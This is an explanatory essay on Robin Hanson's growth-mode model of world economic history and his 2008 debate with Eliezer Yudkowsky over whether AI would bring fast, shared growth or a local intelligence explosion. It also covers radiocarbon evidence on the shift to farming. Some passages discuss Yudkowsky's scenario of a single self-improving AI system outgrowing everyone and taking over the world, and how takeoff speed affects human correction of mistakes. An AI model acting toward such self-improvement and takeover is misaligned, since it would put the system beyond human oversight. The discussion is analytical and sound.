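# Economic growth modes as the gradualist alternative to a local intelligence explosion

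## What the gradualists of 2008 forecast

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improved version improves itself further until the system far exceeds human ability. Writers disagree about how sudden this would be and whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world. One side is called "gradualist", and its leading figure in 2008 was the economist Robin Hanson. Despite the name, Hanson expected the whole world economy, which by his figures doubled every 15 years or so, to switch within a few years to doubling every week to month. He doubted that any single project would capture most of the gains.

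Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* mistakenly describes Hanson as expecting "a gradual affair", with people inventing and improving technologies over decades or centuries. But in 2010 an economics blogger at Econlib treated it as common knowledge among Hanson's readers that he foresaw a sudden transition to "hyper-growth".

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to Reason's *Robin Hanson*, and by 2008 he was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. His opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was an AI theorist who had long argued that a self-improving machine could overtake humanity very quickly. They debated this in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later collected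 the posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" was their word for the sudden takeoff. Early in the debate, Hanson wrote that he thought they agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. Their largest disagreement, he wrote, was over the chance that a single hand-written AI program would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. He did not list the speed of economic growth as a disagreement.

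### Growth rates, doubling times and two kinds of curve

World product is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Hanson put it at about $50 trillion in his June 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. No price records exist for the distant past, so researchers estimate early world product mainly from population. The growth rate is the percentage by which world product rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate. For a yearly growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 15 years at 4.7%.

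Growth at a fixed percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time is constant. An economy of $50 trillion that grows at 4.7% a year reaches $100 trillion after 15 years, $200 trillion after 30 and $400 trillion after 45.

Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage growth rate rises with size. If an economy of size 1 grows at 1% a year and its growth rate stays proportional to its size, it reaches size 2 after 50 years and is then growing at 2%. It reaches size 4 after 25 more years and size 8 after another 12.5, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to 100 years, so the curve reaches infinity in year 100. At a constant 1%, the same economy would have grown only to about 2.7 by then. No real economy can become infinite, so the model must break down by year 100.

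Which curve an economy follows depends on the strength of a feedback loop in which output funds machines, research and (in earlier times) more people, and these produce more output. Suppose output is proportional to the stock of such inputs raised to a power α, and the economy reinvests a fixed share of its output. If α is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If α is a little below 1, diminishing returns make the growth rate fall. If it is a little above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Economists call this sensitivity a knife edge, and sceptics cite it as an argument against forecasts of runaway growth from AI, as in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*.

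World product has grown far faster in the last two centuries than in the ten thousand years before them. In Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Holden Karnofsky notes that this could come from continuous acceleration, the hyperbolic reading, or from a new growth mode. A growth mode, in Hanson's sense, is a long period of growth at a roughly constant rate, based on one dominant way of producing, such as farming. A transition is the shift from one mode to a much faster one. The hyperbolic reading goes back at least to a 1960 paper on population by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues. Hanson took the growth-mode reading, and in 2000 he fitted a sequence of exponential modes to two million years of estimated output.

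### How fast, exactly

Hanson's 2008 forecast extrapolated from past increases in the growth rate. He estimated that each of the two transitions on record, to farming and to industry, had multiplied the rate by between 60 and 250. If another transition did the same to an economy that doubles every 15 years, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum, the economy would then double in "a week to a month".

That range is faster than his own ratios give. Fifteen years divided by 60 is about three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. Using the 25-year doubling time that Astral Codex Ten gives for today's world economy would instead yield five months to five weeks. Ten years earlier, in the mailing-list message *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The headline number is therefore uncertain, as one should expect of an extrapolation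 from two data points. Still, all the 2008 versions describe an economy that doubles several times a year.

He also wrote that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution (in relative terms), the world economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first visible departure from normal fluctuations, and might grow a millionfold within two more years. That would be twenty doublings, or about one every five weeks.

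I think the source of the misreading lies here.

Hanson likened the coming change to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he measured the length of each against the doubling time of the economy it replaced. The foraging population had doubled about every 250,000 years, and the switch to farming took a few thousand years. The farming economy had doubled about every 900 years, and the switch to industry took a few hundred. For an economy that doubles every 15 years, a comparable switch would take a few years. Estimating from the calendar length of the earlier revolutions instead gives decades or centuries.

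Summaries of the forecast tend to drop Hanson's hedges. He wrote on his blog that the opening of the printed article was put "a bit too boldly". His last draft had said that the economy *may* go through a discontinuity just as dramatic as the earlier two, but the magazine had him expecting a more dramatic one. The abstract of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

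Hanson thought that only something that relieved the shortage of human labour could speed up the entire economy. His favoured candidate was whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular scanned brain that behaves as that brain would. He said explicitly that the growth forecast did not depend on how fast machines got smarter. It would be enough if factories could mass-produce machines that did most mental work only as well as people.

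### Speed and concentration

The phrase "fast takeoff" combines two questions, how fast growth becomes and how concentrated the gains are. The foreword to the 2013 book presents the debate as being about whether AIs could improve their own abilities "very quickly", which covers only the first question. Yudkowsky recognized the second. Under a post in which Hanson listed the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, he complained that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a better title. Treating the questions separately gives four positions.

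| | Many producers share the gains | One project or country takes most of them |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow:** growth stays near its present pace for decades | AI adds modestly to growth across the economy | A leader compounds a small advantage over generations |
| **Fast:** output doubles in months or less | Hanson: the whole world economy speeds up together | Yudkowsky: one AI system improves itself past everyone else |

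The growth economist Charles Jones is a current example of the slow and shared position. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that output depends on the slowest step, or weak link, in a chain of tasks. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the steps. Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly, but he expects only a modest effect on total growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). His argument is about pace and does not forecast who wins, though weak links would hold back a single leading firm as well as everyone else.

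Hanson expected growth to speed up quickly across many producers who buy from and sell to one another. In a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, he concluded that past transitions pointed to moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He still expected some to gain more than others. The first project to build a working emulation would be about a year ahead at most and would make trillions from it, and a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain once had. Human labour would no longer earn most income, while the owners of land and of machine businesses would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. The claim that producers would speed up together does not depend on emulations. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* assumes only AI that lets capital replace labour, so that more capital yields more output and more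 output yields more capital.

Yudkowsky argued for a fast, local intelligence explosion. In Hanson's paraphrase, a single computer might go in a few days from below human intelligence to being smart enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky reworded the argument and declined to put numbers on it, but he expected the runaway system to be "a single coherent cognitive system". World product is an awkward measure for this scenario because it might show nothing unusual until very late.

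None of the debaters forecast the slow and local outcome. A commenter under Hanson's June post came closest, arguing that technology had always let wealth and power concentrate and that further progress would widen the gap. Hanson replied that world inequality had reached its peak because the rich had become richer while the poorest remained at subsistence level.

How fast growth speeds up and how widely the gains are shared are separate questions, but the answers affect each other. Yudkowsky joked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." If a project grows slowly enough, outsiders can buy into it or copy it. Faster growth makes a lead larger. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a year's lead amounts to less than 5%. In one that doubles every month, it amounts to twelve doublings, a factor of about 4,000, provided that the leader can grow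 at the new rate alone. Hanson thought it could not, because it would depend on suppliers, customers and regulators, and because its innovations would leak to rivals. His forecast of shared gains therefore rests on trade and leakage rather than slow growth, which makes it more vulnerable than the word "gradualist" implies.

### What depends on the answer

Astral Codex Ten gives the usual account of the stakes, which places takeoffs on a single scale from slow to fast. In a slow takeoff, people see the change coming, can test systems a little weaker than humans, involve governments and learn from mistakes, and no single actor controls the result. In a fast takeoff, people have little warning and must work out in advance, without trial and error, how to make AI safe, and whoever holds the first system controls what follows.

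In Hanson's scenario, power stays spread among many parties, as in the slow case, but the warning is short. The three years from the first clear sign to annual doubling are less than one term of many governments. It is harder to judge how well mistakes could be corrected. With many producers, one can fail without the rest failing, and rivals can learn from the failure. But if a regulator took a year to write a rule, the economy would be thousands of times larger by the time the rule applied. Hanson also expected fast machine minds to push slow human committees and regulators to the margin, so the parties doing the correcting might not be human. In the slow and local case, people would have decades of warning, but the leader might still grow too strong for them to act on it.

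Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view will want the safety theory finished before the first capable system exists. Hanson advised anyone worried about a single winner to promote whatever narrows the gap between competitors, including information leaks, shared technical standards and deals in which rivals hold stakes in one another.

Three questions are enough to place any past or forecast case on the grid: how much faster did growth become, over what period, and who got ahead? For farming and industry, estimates of world product help answer the first two. The third requires evidence about which peoples and countries gained and how soon the others caught up.

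## Hanson's fit of growth modes to two million years of output

The growth rates behind Hanson's forecast come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper he began in 1998 and revised through 2000. His May 2000 web text gives the data, formulas and tables. In it, he expected the next growth mode to have a doubling time measured in "weeks, not years". By December 2000 he had changed the abstract to "days, not years". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the May estimates range from 9 to 16 days.

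Economists had long used exponential growth to describe single periods, such as the half century after 1950, and historians had divided the past into hunting, farming and industry. Hanson knew of nobody who had combined the two by fitting all of human history as a series of exponential modes. Open Philanthropy also credits him as the first to study output, rather than population, over so long a span.

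### The 54 data points

Hanson took his figures from Bradford DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley who had estimated world product back to one million B.C. DeLong started from population and used a simple linear rule to estimate income per head from population growth. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so a bigger economy meant more people. Hanson expressed output as the number of people it could have kept alive at subsistence.

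For the time before 10,000 B.C., DeLong had relied on population guesses that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Hanson replaced these with two newer estimates. The first, based on genetic evidence, was about ten thousand people at two million B.C. The second was about half a million people sometime between one million and 500,000 B.C., which Hanson placed at 750,000 B.C. The resulting series has 54 points.

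Only those two points fall before 10,000 B.C., so the other 52 cover less than 1% of the period. The growth rate of the foraging era is therefore close to the slope of a line between its two ends. Growth from ten thousand people to about four million is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years over two million years. The geneticists whose estimate Hanson used wrote only that they "cannot reject exponential growth" over that period, which is much weaker than observing it. Critics of the ancient data have emphasized this, and their objections apply to every model of the period, including Hanson's.

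Hanson added one more mode as a reference, the growth of animal brains before humans. Since animals became common in the fossil record about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal has doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size (measured as body volume to the power 2/3) has doubled about every 50 million. Maximum brain size therefore grew by 1/50 + (2/3)(1/70) doublings per million years, which is one doubling every 34 million years, or 16 in all. He conceded that growth in brain size does not obviously correspond to growth in world product, but one of the three speed-ups in his preferred forecast comes from the brain mode.

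### Adding exponentials together

The simpler of his two models treats world product as a sum of four terms:

Y(t) = A₁·2^(t/T₁) + A₂·2^(t/T₂) + A₃·2^(t/T₃) + A₄·2^(t/T₄)

Each of the model's four terms has a starting size A and a doubling time T, so the model has eight adjustable numbers. Hanson chose the values that minimised the squared differences between the logarithms of the model's output and those of the data. Using logarithms makes a 10% error count equally in 5000 B.C. and in 1990.

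A sum of this kind produces distinct eras without further assumptions. Suppose one sector has size 1,000 and doubles every century, while another has size 1 and doubles every decade. For several decades the small sector adds little to total output. After about 110 years the two are equal, and a few decades later the whole economy is doubling roughly every ten years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest term | Halvings of the doubling time since the previous mode | Doublings of world product due to the mode |
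|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million B.C. | – | about 16 |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million B.C. | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 B.C. | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

The last column compares world product at the end of a mode's period with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then.

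In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the economist David Roodman points out that the model, taken literally, has the odd implication that every mode was already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and each needed a different length of time to grow large enough to notice. For example, if the industrial term equaled the output of about two billion people at subsistence in 1903, halving it every 15 years going back takes it below the output of one person by about 1440. Since nobody thinks an industrial economy that small existed, the model is better read as a compact description of when growth rates changed.

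Hanson objected to the unnamed 58-year term in his own fit because he could not match it to any historical form of production. It seemed to be needed only because the shift from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum of terms allows. Dropping it to leave three terms made the fit visibly much worse.

### How sharp a transition is

To deal with this he replaced the plus sign with a CES combination (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), a formula that economists use to describe how well one input can stand in for another. For two modes x and y it is

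C(x, y, a) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When the power a equals 1, this is x + y. As a rises towards infinity, the result approaches the larger of the two, so in the limit the economy switches instantly to the faster mode once that mode overtakes the slower one. As a falls towards 0, the switch takes longer and longer. Hanson combined hunting with farming using one power, then combined the result with industry using another.

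In this formula, the overall growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. The weight on the new mode, yᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ), follows an S-shaped curve over time. If the new mode is much faster than the old, its weight climbs from 10% to 90% in roughly 6.3 × T/a years, where T is the new mode's doubling time. A larger power a therefore makes the transition faster.

| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the old mode | Halvings of the doubling time since the previous mode | Doublings of world product due to the mode | CES power |
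|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million B.C. | – | 16 | – |
| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | A.D. 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

With a power of 2.4, the shift to farming took about 2,400 years by this measure, or 1% of the foraging economy's doubling time. With a power of 0.094, the shift to industry took about 425 years, or nearly half the farming economy's doubling time. The shift to industry therefore took fewer years but was far more gradual relative to the doubling time of the economy it replaced.

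Hanson read a power above 1 as a sign that the new mode substitutes for the old, and a power below 1 as a sign that the two complement each other. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming displaced hunting. Better farming released workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better methods, so both kept contributing for a long time. The low power for industry may also arise because industry reached different countries at different dates, which would appear as one long transition in a single curve for the whole world.

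The industrial row puzzled readers, since the economy was doubling about every 15 years, not every 6.3, and a date of 2020 seemed to put the Industrial Revolution in the future. Hal Finney, a member of the mailing list where Hanson announced a revision in March 2000, asked whether farming still produced more than industry and whether industry could really sustain a doubling every 6.3 years. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, replied that the world was still in the middle of the transition, where the growth rate is only half of what it will be at the end. This follows from the formula, because the two modes have equal weight at the midpoint.

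Hanson promised to look into Finney's other question, and by May he had accepted that "farming" and "industry" could not be literal names, since much of the economy outside farming would have to belong to the old mode. The formula creates a bigger problem than he acknowledged. At a power of 0.094, it combines two equal parts into a whole about 1,600 times as large as either, so x and y cannot be the measurable outputs of two sectors.

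Hanson looked for something that might have been growing at the industrial rate inside the farming economy. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. The number of "important" discoveries had doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. He took this to suggest, "though only weakly", that the industrial mode consisted of specialists who exchange knowledge through subject networks, whereas farming had relied on seeds and tools passing from neighbour to neighbour. In the simplest models he cited, nobody could have started the faster mode earlier because a mode becomes possible only once the economy is large, dense or skilled enough.

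### How well the curves fit

The four-term sum misses the data by 1.8% on average and the CES model by 1.7%. The best hyperbolic curve misses by 10% and goes to infinity in 2004. Hanson preferred the CES model, which has the same number of adjustable parameters as the sum and a total squared error 8.5% smaller. Most of the sum model's remaining error came from a set of waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

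The comparison with the hyperbola is less decisive than it looks because a simple hyperbola has at most three adjustable parameters, while Hanson's model has eight. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objected that Hanson, like most others in the literature, never settled how to measure goodness of fit.

Hanson's own two models fit the 54 data points almost equally well, and this matters more for his forecast because they lead to very different predictions about what comes next. In one, the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, and the transition to that rate is largely complete. In the other, it will double every 6.3 years once a centuries-long transition is over.

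### How fast the next mode would be

To extrapolate, Hanson assumed that every transition draws its size from the same unchanging distribution. The past speed-ups then serve as samples of the next one. In the CES model the doubling time halved 7.2, 7.3 or 7.9 times at each step. Industry's 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, so the calculation is

- 329 / 2^7.2 ≈ 2.2 weeks, if the next step resembles the one from farming to industry;
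- 329 / 2^7.3 ≈ 2.1 weeks, if it resembles the one from brain growth to hunting;
- 329 / 2^7.9 ≈ 1.4 weeks, if it resembles the one from hunting to farming.

Hanson, working with unrounded figures, reported 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision comes from the choice of model. The same calculation with the four-term sum starts from 15 years and divides by 2 to the power of 1.9, 3.9, 7.2 or 8.1, which gives 4 years, 1 year, 0.1 years or 0.05 years (under three weeks). This resembles the range of one month to four years that Hanson had announced in June 1998. The CES model brought all three samples close together by merging the two small recent steps into one large one.

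Three similar speed-ups are also weak evidence that the next will be similar. If past and future speed-ups are independent draws from one distribution, the next has only a one-half chance of falling within the range of the previous three. Excluding brain size, which measures something other than output, leaves two speed-ups, and the chance that the next falls between them is one third.

Hanson illustrated such a transition with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same low CES power as the Industrial Revolution. If the new mode first became noticeable in 2041, world growth would be 6% above its previous rate that year (5.3% instead of 5%, say) and less than 0.4% above it the year before. By 2047 world product would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. The weighted-average formula gives about three years for the middle part of the transition, or about six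 weeks with farming's sharper power of 2.4.

### When it would come

To estimate when the next growth mode would begin, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. He counted the doublings in two ways, and the resulting dates vary widely.

He also measured each mode's length by the extra doublings of world product it caused. On this measure, the CES model gave a date for the next transition of 1976 if industry lasted as long as farming, 1996 if it lasted as long as hunting, and 2072 if it lasted as long as the brain-growth era. The first two dates had already passed, so industry had added more doublings than either farming or hunting, although according to the model it had not yet fully arrived. The four-term sum gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162.

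He then counted each mode's own doublings during the years it dominated. For industry, that count starts in 2020, when it overtakes the old mode in the CES model. If industry goes through as many doublings as farming did (7.6), at 6.3 years each, the count ends in 2067. Using hunting's 8.9 doublings gives 2075, and using brain growth's 16 gives 2120.

In a shorter account for IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson counted nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, and concluded that "we seem already overdue". By comparison with the 16 doublings of brain size, he expected the next transition around 2075. Reaching 16 would take six more doublings, which at the article's rate of one every 15 years would run to the late 2090s, so the 2075 date seems to come from the CES model, which had given 2072.

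The same mixture probably explains why the article's headline range of a week to a month is shorter than its own ratios imply. Dividing the older 6.3 years, instead of 15, by the 60- to 250-fold speed-up gives nine days to five and a half weeks, close to Hanson's range. But the 60 comes from dividing 900 by a 15-year doubling time, so combining it with 6.3 years uses two incompatible estimates of how fast industry grows. The claim that world product might grow a millionfold within two years of reaching annual doubling also depends on a doubling time of roughly a week to a month.

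Hanson's later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, gives a looser forecast that within "a century or so" the economy will change, over five years or less, to a mode in which it doubles every month or faster.

| Statement | Next doubling time | Date of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing list, June 1998 | one month to four years | within about 50 years |
| May 2000, sum of four exponentials | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
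| May 2000, CES model | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 1976, 1996 or 2072; by the other count 2067, 2075 or 2120 |
| Abstract, December 2000 | "days, not years" | within the next century |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | a week to a month | overdue, or around 2075 |
| Overcoming Bias | a month or faster | within a century or so |

A commenter under the blog post complained that the forecast of timing is not much of a prediction, because most of its readers would be dead if growth took off in 2130. That forecast is consistent with almost any outcome before the twenty-second century, although the forecast of speed is specific enough to be proven wrong.

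### The test on data up to 1900

Hanson tested the models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their projections for the next century with actual growth. The four-term sum implied that world product would grow by a factor of 35 between 1900 and 2000, close to the actual factor of 37. The CES model, which he preferred, implied a factor of only 22, mainly because the shortened data put the crossover to industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final industrial doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years from the full data. Hanson concluded that these models estimate growth rates better than dates.

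The 35 is impressive because a curve fitted to the nineteenth century picked up a growth rate that was not yet dominant. In the full fit, the 15-year term becomes the largest only in 1903. But Hanson left out the twentieth century only when fitting the parameters. He chose the model's form and number of terms after seeing how that century had turned out.

The test also concerns growth within a mode that had already begun. His forecast for the next mode assumes that past transitions reveal the size and date of one that has not started. We can test that assumption on the Industrial Revolution with the numbers in his CES table. Output doubled every 909 years in the farming era, and the doubling time had halved 7.3 and 7.9 times in earlier transitions. A farming-era forecaster who knew this would have expected an industrial doubling time of 5.8 or 3.8 years. If the true figure is 6.3 years, the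 forecast was a striking success. If it is the 15 years or more that statisticians have recorded, the forecast was three to five times too fast. The date would have been badly wrong in either case, because a forecaster who assumed that farming would last as many doublings as hunting would have expected industry to overtake it around A.D. 3200.

### Growth since 2000

In the CES model, the industrial economy's doubling time eventually falls to 6.3 years, which means growth of between 11% and 12% a year. Comparing that figure with today's growth would be unfair, because the transition takes centuries and growth would not reach 10% until about 2200. Hanson's published parameters also imply growth rates along the way that readers can now check, rising from 3.7% a year in 1950 to 5.1% in 2000, 5.7% in 2020 and 5.8% in 2025.

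World growth has not followed it. According to Roodman, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year. Growth was 3.3% in 2024, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). In October 2026 the IMF put growth at 3.5% in 2025 and projected 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

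| | Growth in world product, 2000 to 2019 | Growth rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CES model | 2.7-fold | 5.8% |
| Sum of four exponentials | 2.4-fold | 4.7% |
| Recorded | 2.0-fold | 3.5% |

Both models overshot. World product in 2019 was about a quarter below the path of the CES model, which Hanson preferred, and about 15% below the path of the simple sum. In the test on data up to 1900, the simple sum had missed by only 5% over a century. The direction of change is also wrong. In the CES model, growth keeps rising through this period, but recent growth of 3% to 3.5% is lower than the 4.7% that corresponds to a 15-year doubling time.

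Hanson seems to have given up the 6.3-year doubling time. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), he still wrote that the world was "slowly approaching" a doubling time of about six years, 150 times as fast as in the farming era. By 2008 he described output as approaching a steady doubling time of about 15 years. He added that the economist Angus Maddison's historical statistics showed fairly steady growth from 1950 to 2003 and gave little support to the idea that growth had been accelerating. In the CES model, the growth rate rises by about two fifths over those years.

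This failure affects the forecast of the next mode, because industry's doubling time enters the calculation twice, as the starting point and as one end of the ratio. If industry doubles every T years, farming doubled every 909 years, and the next step repeats the last one, the next doubling time is T²/909 years. That is 2.3 weeks if T is 6.3 years, three months if T is 15, and nearly five months if T is 19, the doubling time observed since 2000. Tripling T makes the forecast doubling time nine times longer. If the next step instead repeats the larger jump from hunting to farming, a T of 19 years gives about four weeks.

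So the record since publication is evidence against doubling times of "days" and "weeks" and in favour of one to five months. An economy that doubled every five months would still grow more than fivefold in a year, which no national economy has ever done. The record doesn't test the prediction that a new mode will arrive, since the dates Hanson derived from the dominance of industry begin in 2067.

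### Reasoning from two or three transitions

Hanson said the extrapolation applies if a faster mode is possible at all, if history really is a series of exponential modes, and if a new transition resembles the old ones. He thought it "certainly possible" that the economy was nearing fundamental limits, and he doubted that anyone should expect an endless series of ever faster modes. He asked only whether a world that had seen four modes might see one more. Even a "slow" next mode, with the economy doubling every two years for twenty doublings, would be over in forty years, and he thought growth would very likely reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

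Hanson changed the wording of his conclusion between versions. In May 2000 he found it hard to avoid concluding that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, with a doubling time "perhaps as short as two weeks". In the later text that Cold Takes quotes, the world economy "could see" such a change, with a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". He had become less sure that the transition would come and more definite about its speed. Growth since 2000 suggests that he should have hedged the speed.

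Karnofsky, writing in Cold Takes, judged that there are no very strong reasons for growth modes to follow any particular pattern in their timing or in the growth they bring, but that the extrapolation looks reasonable as a best guess. The weakness he identified is real, because Hanson had no law connecting one mode to the next, as a physicist does when extrapolating a planet's orbit. Hanson's minimum-scale story explains why a transition might wait for a larger economy, but not why the next speed-up should be 100-fold rather than threefold, or why farming's doublings should be a guide to industry's. The unnamed 58-year term is another reason for caution. If it was a mode in its own right, then at least one past transition multiplied growth by about four, and the smallest estimate of the next jump is ordinary by historical standards.

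But anyone who expects growth to stay near 3% is also extrapolating from a single mode. There has been no transition to a faster mode in the two centuries since industry took hold, but farming also went several thousand years without one until its last few hundred years. When critics called his numbers fantastic, Hanson replied that a correct forecast of either earlier transition would have seemed just as fantastic to the people living before it. That is a good reason to take a new mode seriously, but it gives little help in choosing between estimates of two weeks and five months.

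World product adds up everyone's output, so a curve fitted to it looks the same whether a new way of producing spreads evenly or enriches one region while the rest stand still. In the CES model, farming arrives over 2,400 years, which could mean that foragers everywhere took up crops or that a few farming peoples multiplied until they outnumbered everyone else.

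## The shift from foraging to farming

The doubling times in Hanson's CES model imply that the economy grew by about 0.0003% a year under foraging (hunting, fishing and gathering) and 0.076% a year under farming. In the model, the changeover took a few millennia and was centred on 4856 B.C. Hanson added that farming populations had already been growing for several millennia by then, as a small sector in a world of foragers.

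His figures for 10,000 B.C. to modern times ultimately come from population estimates that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Since then, archaeologists have learned to estimate growth rates from what people left in the ground.

### Estimating population from radiocarbon dates

Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can date charcoal, bone or seeds by measuring how much remains. More people light more fires and throw away more bones, so a century with many datable remains probably had more people than one with few.

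The amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied, so researchers first convert each measurement into a range of possible calendar years, with a probability for each. They add up these probabilities over thousands of samples to get a curve called a summed probability distribution. They then correct the curve for the loss of older material and fit a straight line to its logarithm. The slope of that line is the growth rate. The curve gives only relative population size, so it can show that a population doubled but not whether it started from five thousand people or fifty thousand.

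*Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* credits the archaeologist Rick with identifying three biases in the method. People may leave more or less datable material per head (creation bias), old material may decay or wash away (preservation bias), and archaeologists may dig and date some periods more than others (investigation bias). Investigation bias can be severe. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, divided a global database into 17 regions and analysed only eight, partly because these seemed the least biased. Southern Asia had many dates from 8,000 to 4,000 years ago and none before or after, probably because of what archaeologists chose to study.

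Preservation bias matters most for long-run growth, because the gradual loss of old material looks like a growing population. The usual correction formula counts a sample from 13,000 years ago 2.4 times as heavily as one from 6,000 years ago. Over that span it lowers the measured growth rate by about 0.012 percentage points a year, which is large relative to rates of around 0.04%. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* describes the correction as the best available but "not universally accepted". *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* points out that it is also unclear what researchers are counting. For example, ten samples from one hearth might come from a single evening or from ten different winters.

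Skeletons provide an independent check, because a growing population buries a larger share of young people. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports no trend in the share of immature skeletons among European foragers, then a rise for about 720 years from the first farming, then nearly 1,000 years of relative stability. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds a similar pattern in radiocarbon dates from the central Mediterranean, with growth from 8,100 years ago, a peak around 7,500 years ago and a decline until about 6,450 years ago. In both cases, farming brought six or seven centuries of growth and then a pause or a fall, quite unlike a steady doubling every 909 years.

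### Different regions sped up at different dates

Lima and colleagues looked for the date at which each region's curve shifted most sharply to a higher level. The rise usually began well before that date.

| Region | Rise begins (years ago) | Main shift (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 12,000 | 10,440 |
| Europe | 8,200 | 6,390 |
| East Asia | 8,000 | 5,700 |
| South America | about 7,000 | 4,500 |
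| West Africa | 6,600 | 3,900 |
| North America | 5,100 | 2,700 |
| South Africa | 4,500 | 2,600 |
| Australia | 4,300 | 2,300 |

The regions' main shifts are spread over more than 8,000 years. When farming overtook foraging in Hanson's model, about 6,800 years ago, only the Middle East had passed its main shift. The dates are rough because the procedure allows only one break per region and would miss a second. Australia fits a farming explanation worst, because its people still lived by foraging when the curve rose.

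### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado are even harder to reconcile with Hanson's account. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, summed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from the two states and found that the population grew by 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at the same rate, within the margin of error. At the measured rate, the foragers' population grew nearly eighteenfold over those 7,000 years, compared with about 2% at Hanson's foraging rate.

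The archaeologist Robert Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, accepted both the method and the result.

The finding is surprising because women seem to have had about two more children each after their communities took up farming. Zahid and colleagues calculated that, if death rates resembled those of modern foragers, a population would grow by 0.04% a year when women had 4.11 births each and by 0.08% when they had 4.15. One extra birth for every 25 women would therefore double the growth rate. Two extra births per woman would have made populations grow far faster unless deaths rose almost as much, so births and deaths must have tracked each other closely. By the same arithmetic, about one extra birth for every thirteen women would account for the entire increase from Hanson's foraging growth rate to his farming rate.

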